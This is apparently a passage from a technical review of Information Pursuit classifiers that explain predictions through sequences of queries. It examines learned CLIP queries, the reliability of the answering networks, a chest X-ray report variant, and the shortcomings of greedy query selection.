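Kolek and colleagues used training to choose the queries from about 300,000 phrases. Each query is the phrase nearest to a movable point in the space where CLIP compares text with images. Training moves these points to reduce the classifier's loss, updating them once for every four updates to the networks. The learned queries gave higher accuracy than queries written by a language model on all six datasets tested. Updating the points and networks together lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten queries from 95.1% to 87.0%, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-100.

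The authors say the gains come "at no expense of interpretability", because every query is still a phrase in ordinary language. Their examples make this doubtful. During training, "driver" became "driver on the road" and then "van on the road", which is clear enough. But "wide mouth" became "feeding mouth" and then "freight maul", which means nothing as a question about a photograph. The loss favours phrases whose CLIP scores help the classifier and has no term for whether a person understands them.

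### Where the answers come from

A V-IP explanation is faithful to the answers, because the classifier uses nothing else, but it does not show how the system obtained them. For the bird photographs, the answering network learned from annotations that the team had made uniform within each species. If more than half of a species' photographs had an attribute, the team marked it as present in all of them, and otherwise as absent from all of them.

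The network therefore learned what a species usually looks like, even where a photograph shows something else. A brown young bird counts as white if most photographs of its species show white adults. The network could give such answers by recognising the species and then reporting its usual attributes. If it does, the hidden network identifies the bird first and V-IP then works out the species from its answers, so the answers come from the identification they are supposed to explain. High accuracy cannot rule this out, because the shortcut would raise accuracy.

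CLIP creates a different problem, because its answer is a score. In one ImageNet example from the 2024 paper, the first query was "ingredients label" and the answer was −1.35. After 11 queries, most of the probability was on bison, bighorn and Arabian camel, yet the last query was about shrimp. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that nobody can follow this reasoning, because nobody knows which other images would score −1.35. They propose that a history of queries and answers is interpretable only if a person shown any image could tell whether the image fits it. A "yes" to "mammal" passes this test. Colour patches pass only trivially, because an exact 8×8 patch will fit almost no photograph except the one it came from.

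Rounding CLIP's scores to "yes" or "no" makes the answers readable but often wrong. The team labelled about 2,000 image-concept pairs for each dataset and checked several answering systems against these labels. The systems included the team's own Concept-QA, a small network that runs on top of CLIP, and BLIP-2, a much larger model built to answer questions about images.

| Dataset | CLIP, rounded: accuracy | BLIP-2: accuracy | Concept-QA: accuracy | Concept-QA: F1 |
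|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50% | 86% | 87% | 0.56 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 49% | 87% | 83% | 0.45 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 56% | 70% | 80% | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66% | 83% | 80% | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 87% | 80% | 0.38 |

On ImageNet, rounded CLIP answers were no more accurate than random guesses. Chan and colleagues had earlier found 88.2% agreement between CLIP and the human annotations of the birds, but that test was easier. They tuned the threshold on annotated photographs, and always answering "no" would also have scored well because any one bird lacks most of the 312 attributes. The 2024 sample instead contained equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers from each system.

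F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of concepts present that get a "yes". If the two shares were equal, Concept-QA's F1 of 0.56 on ImageNet would mean that 44% of its "yes" answers were wrong. Its advantage over BLIP-2 is mainly speed, as it takes 0.04 seconds per answer and BLIP-2 takes 1.52. Because V-IP needs every answer for every training image, one pass through ImageNet would have taken BLIP-2 about 4,128 hours on a graphics processor of the time, compared with half an hour for Concept-QA.

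Concept-QA's training answers have the same weakness as the bird answers, because the network can do well by recognising the class first. For each class, GPT judged whether a concept matters for recognising it. If not, the training answer was "no" for every photograph of that class, so a jacket is marked absent even when it is visible next to a tiger. Otherwise, the training answer was CLIP's score.

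For a photograph of a great white shark, Concept-QA wrongly answered that the animal did not live near water, so V-IP used several queries to check for snakes. A later query established that it was a marine animal, and by the thirteenth query V-IP had narrowed the label to three kinds of shark. The paper presents this as an example of transparent reasoning, and a reader can see where the reasoning went wrong.

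The later steps are less reassuring. V-IP ruled out the hammerhead partly because the animal had no "hard, spiny shell". The paper calls such a shell a hammerhead characteristic, but no shark has a shell. A "no" can count against hammerheads only if Concept-QA tends to answer "yes" for them.

This can happen because mutual information depends on how answers vary with the label, not on whether they are true. If a network always swapped "yes" and "no" for one query, that query would keep all its information and a retrained V-IP would be just as accurate, but every explanation that used the query would be false. Someone has to check the answers separately, as the 2024 team did.

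Kolek and colleagues return to rounded CLIP scores. For each photograph, they rescale the scores so that the best-matching query gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then count anything above 0.5 as "yes". Every photograph therefore gets at least one "yes", and adding a query to the list can change the answers to other queries. "Yes" means that the phrase matches well compared with the other phrases, which is weaker than saying the concept is present. The CLIP column in the table uses the same rule, but with a smaller CLIP model and different queries.

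In the paper's jellyfish example, CLIP's answer to "anemone" was wrongly "yes". Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge the error and call for a more reliable source of answers. Using raw scores instead of "yes" and "no" raised accuracy on the birds from 74.5% to 81.7% after 100 queries, but the gain comes from information a reader cannot interpret.

A user who spots a wrong answer can correct it. Chan and colleagues show a photograph of an aeroplane that V-IP classified as a ship after CLIP gave a positive score to "a nest". When they changed that one score to −1, the prediction became "airplane" with high confidence. This only works if the user notices the mistake, which is easy when the answer is about a nest but harder when it is about the shape of a bird's bill.

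### Answers from a written report

Text makes checking easier because the evidence is already in words. *IP-CRR* classifies written reports on chest X-rays, and each query is whether a report supports a particular fact. The team extracted more than 590,000 facts from over 220,000 reports, grouped similar ones and kept one from each group. Removing near-duplicates left 520 facts, such as "moderate size hiatal hernia". The team then used the language model Flan-T5 to label each pair of fact and report "yes", "no" or "unknown".

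The third answer, "unknown", is necessary because a report may not mention the heart. IP-CRR codes it as 0, the same value that V-IP's masking gives to a query it has not asked. Unless the network also receives the mask as a second input, it cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot use what a radiologist's omission might suggest.

The team measured average precision for six conditions. This score, which is at most 1, is high when reports with the condition rank above those without it. The results use all 520 answers, so they measure the best performance the queries allow, not the quality of a short explanation.

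| Condition | IP-CRR | Concept bottleneck model | CXR-BERT, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.972 | 0.947 | 0.984 |
| Calcification of the aorta | 0.578 | 0.345 | 0.992 |
| Support devices | 0.959 | 0.934 | 0.970 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.892 | 0.791 | 0.964 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.962 |
| Pneumonia | 0.468 | 0.432 | 0.641 |

IP-CRR did better than the other interpretable model on every condition and worse than CXR-BERT, a black box that reads the whole report. The authors attribute the gap to CXR-BERT's larger and more complex network. Network size cannot easily explain why the gap is 0.414 for calcification of the aorta but only 0.012 for lung opacity, since IP-CRR uses the same small network for both. More likely, the 520 facts cover calcification poorly or Flan-T5 answers questions about it incorrectly. Training a black box on the same 520 answers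 would help show whether the problem lies in the facts and answers or in a weak classifier, as it did in the V-IP paper.

For lung opacity, IP-CRR reached an average precision of nearly 0.95 with 30 queries and 0.97 with 100. A radiologist can check each answer against a sentence in the report, or note that no such sentence exists. This gives more reason to trust the answers than if a network had produced them from a photograph. However, IP-CRR explains only what the report implies, and it can't be used to check whether the report is right about the patient.

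### What greedy selection can miss

Even with good questions and correct answers, V-IP still looks only one step ahead, because finding the shortest strategy is NP-complete.

In 2022, Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved that this costs little in one special case. If the input determines the label, and Q contains every yes/no question whose answer the label determines, the average number of queries satisfies

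$$H(Y) \le \text{average number of IP queries} \le H(Y) + 1$$

No strategy can average fewer than H(Y) questions, and IP averages at most one more than that. For 200 equally likely species, it would need between 7.6 and 8.6 questions on average. But this guarantee requires a query set that includes "is it one of these 100 species?" for every possible group of 100, and nobody would accept such questions as an explanation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues described guarantees for other query sets as an open problem at the time.

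A short calculation also bounds the average number of queries for more ordinary lists. Suppose again that the label determines every answer, and that at each step some available query has between a 30% and a 70% chance of a "yes". IP then gains at least 0.88 bits per query. It needs H(Y) bits in total, so it asks at most H(Y)/0.88 queries on average, or about 8.7 for the 200 species. If the best available split is sometimes as uneven as 10/90, the limit rises to 16.3.

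The calculation fails when answers vary within a label, and greedy selection can then go wrong. Norcliffe and colleagues gave a simple example at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Each input has d features that are independent coin flips, plus an indicator, a number from 1 to d that identifies the feature holding the label. Reading the indicator and then that feature always gives the label in two queries.

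IP does not start with the indicator, because on its own the indicator says nothing about the label. A coin-flip feature says a little, since it has a 1/d chance of being the one that matters. With ten features, it matches the label 55% of the time and provides about 0.007 bits. IP therefore reads one of these features first. With three or more features, the indicator is then the most informative query, and IP reads it second. With probability 1/d it points to the feature already seen, and IP can stop. Otherwise IP needs a third query, so the average is

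$$2 \cdot \frac{1}{d} + 3\left(1 - \frac{1}{d}\right) = 3 - \frac{1}{d}$$

The loss is less than one query, but it matters when the number of queries is fixed. With ten features and two queries, IP predicts correctly 55% of the time, while the better strategy always does.

IP does worse when the label records whether two particular coin flips agree and Q contains 312 queries, including those two flips. No single query is informative until IP has asked one of the pair by chance. If it breaks ties at random, it needs about 105 queries on average, when two would be enough. It may also stop without asking any queries, because none is informative at first. The 2022 version stops only after several steps in a row without an informative query, which helps only if it asks one of the pair during those steps.

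Milder versions of this pattern are plausible in real data. Knowing a bird's age may barely help to identify its species, but it changes what a brown back indicates. A method that looks one step ahead will tend to select the question about the back first and may never select the one about age.

The usual defense of one-step choices is that methods which plan ahead are harder to train. On news headlines, the reinforcement learner RAM did worse than random queries, and the V-IP paper suggests that learning to choose among 1,000 queries hurt the classifier being trained at the same time. The authors leave a rigorous comparison to future work. Searching two steps ahead would solve both coin-flip examples. For the birds, however, it would have to consider about 97,000 ordered pairs of attributes instead of 312 single ones, and it could still miss a label that depends on three answers together.

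A method that planned ahead could at best roughly halve G-IP's average of 14.7 queries on the bird dataset, if it still had to find the right species every time.
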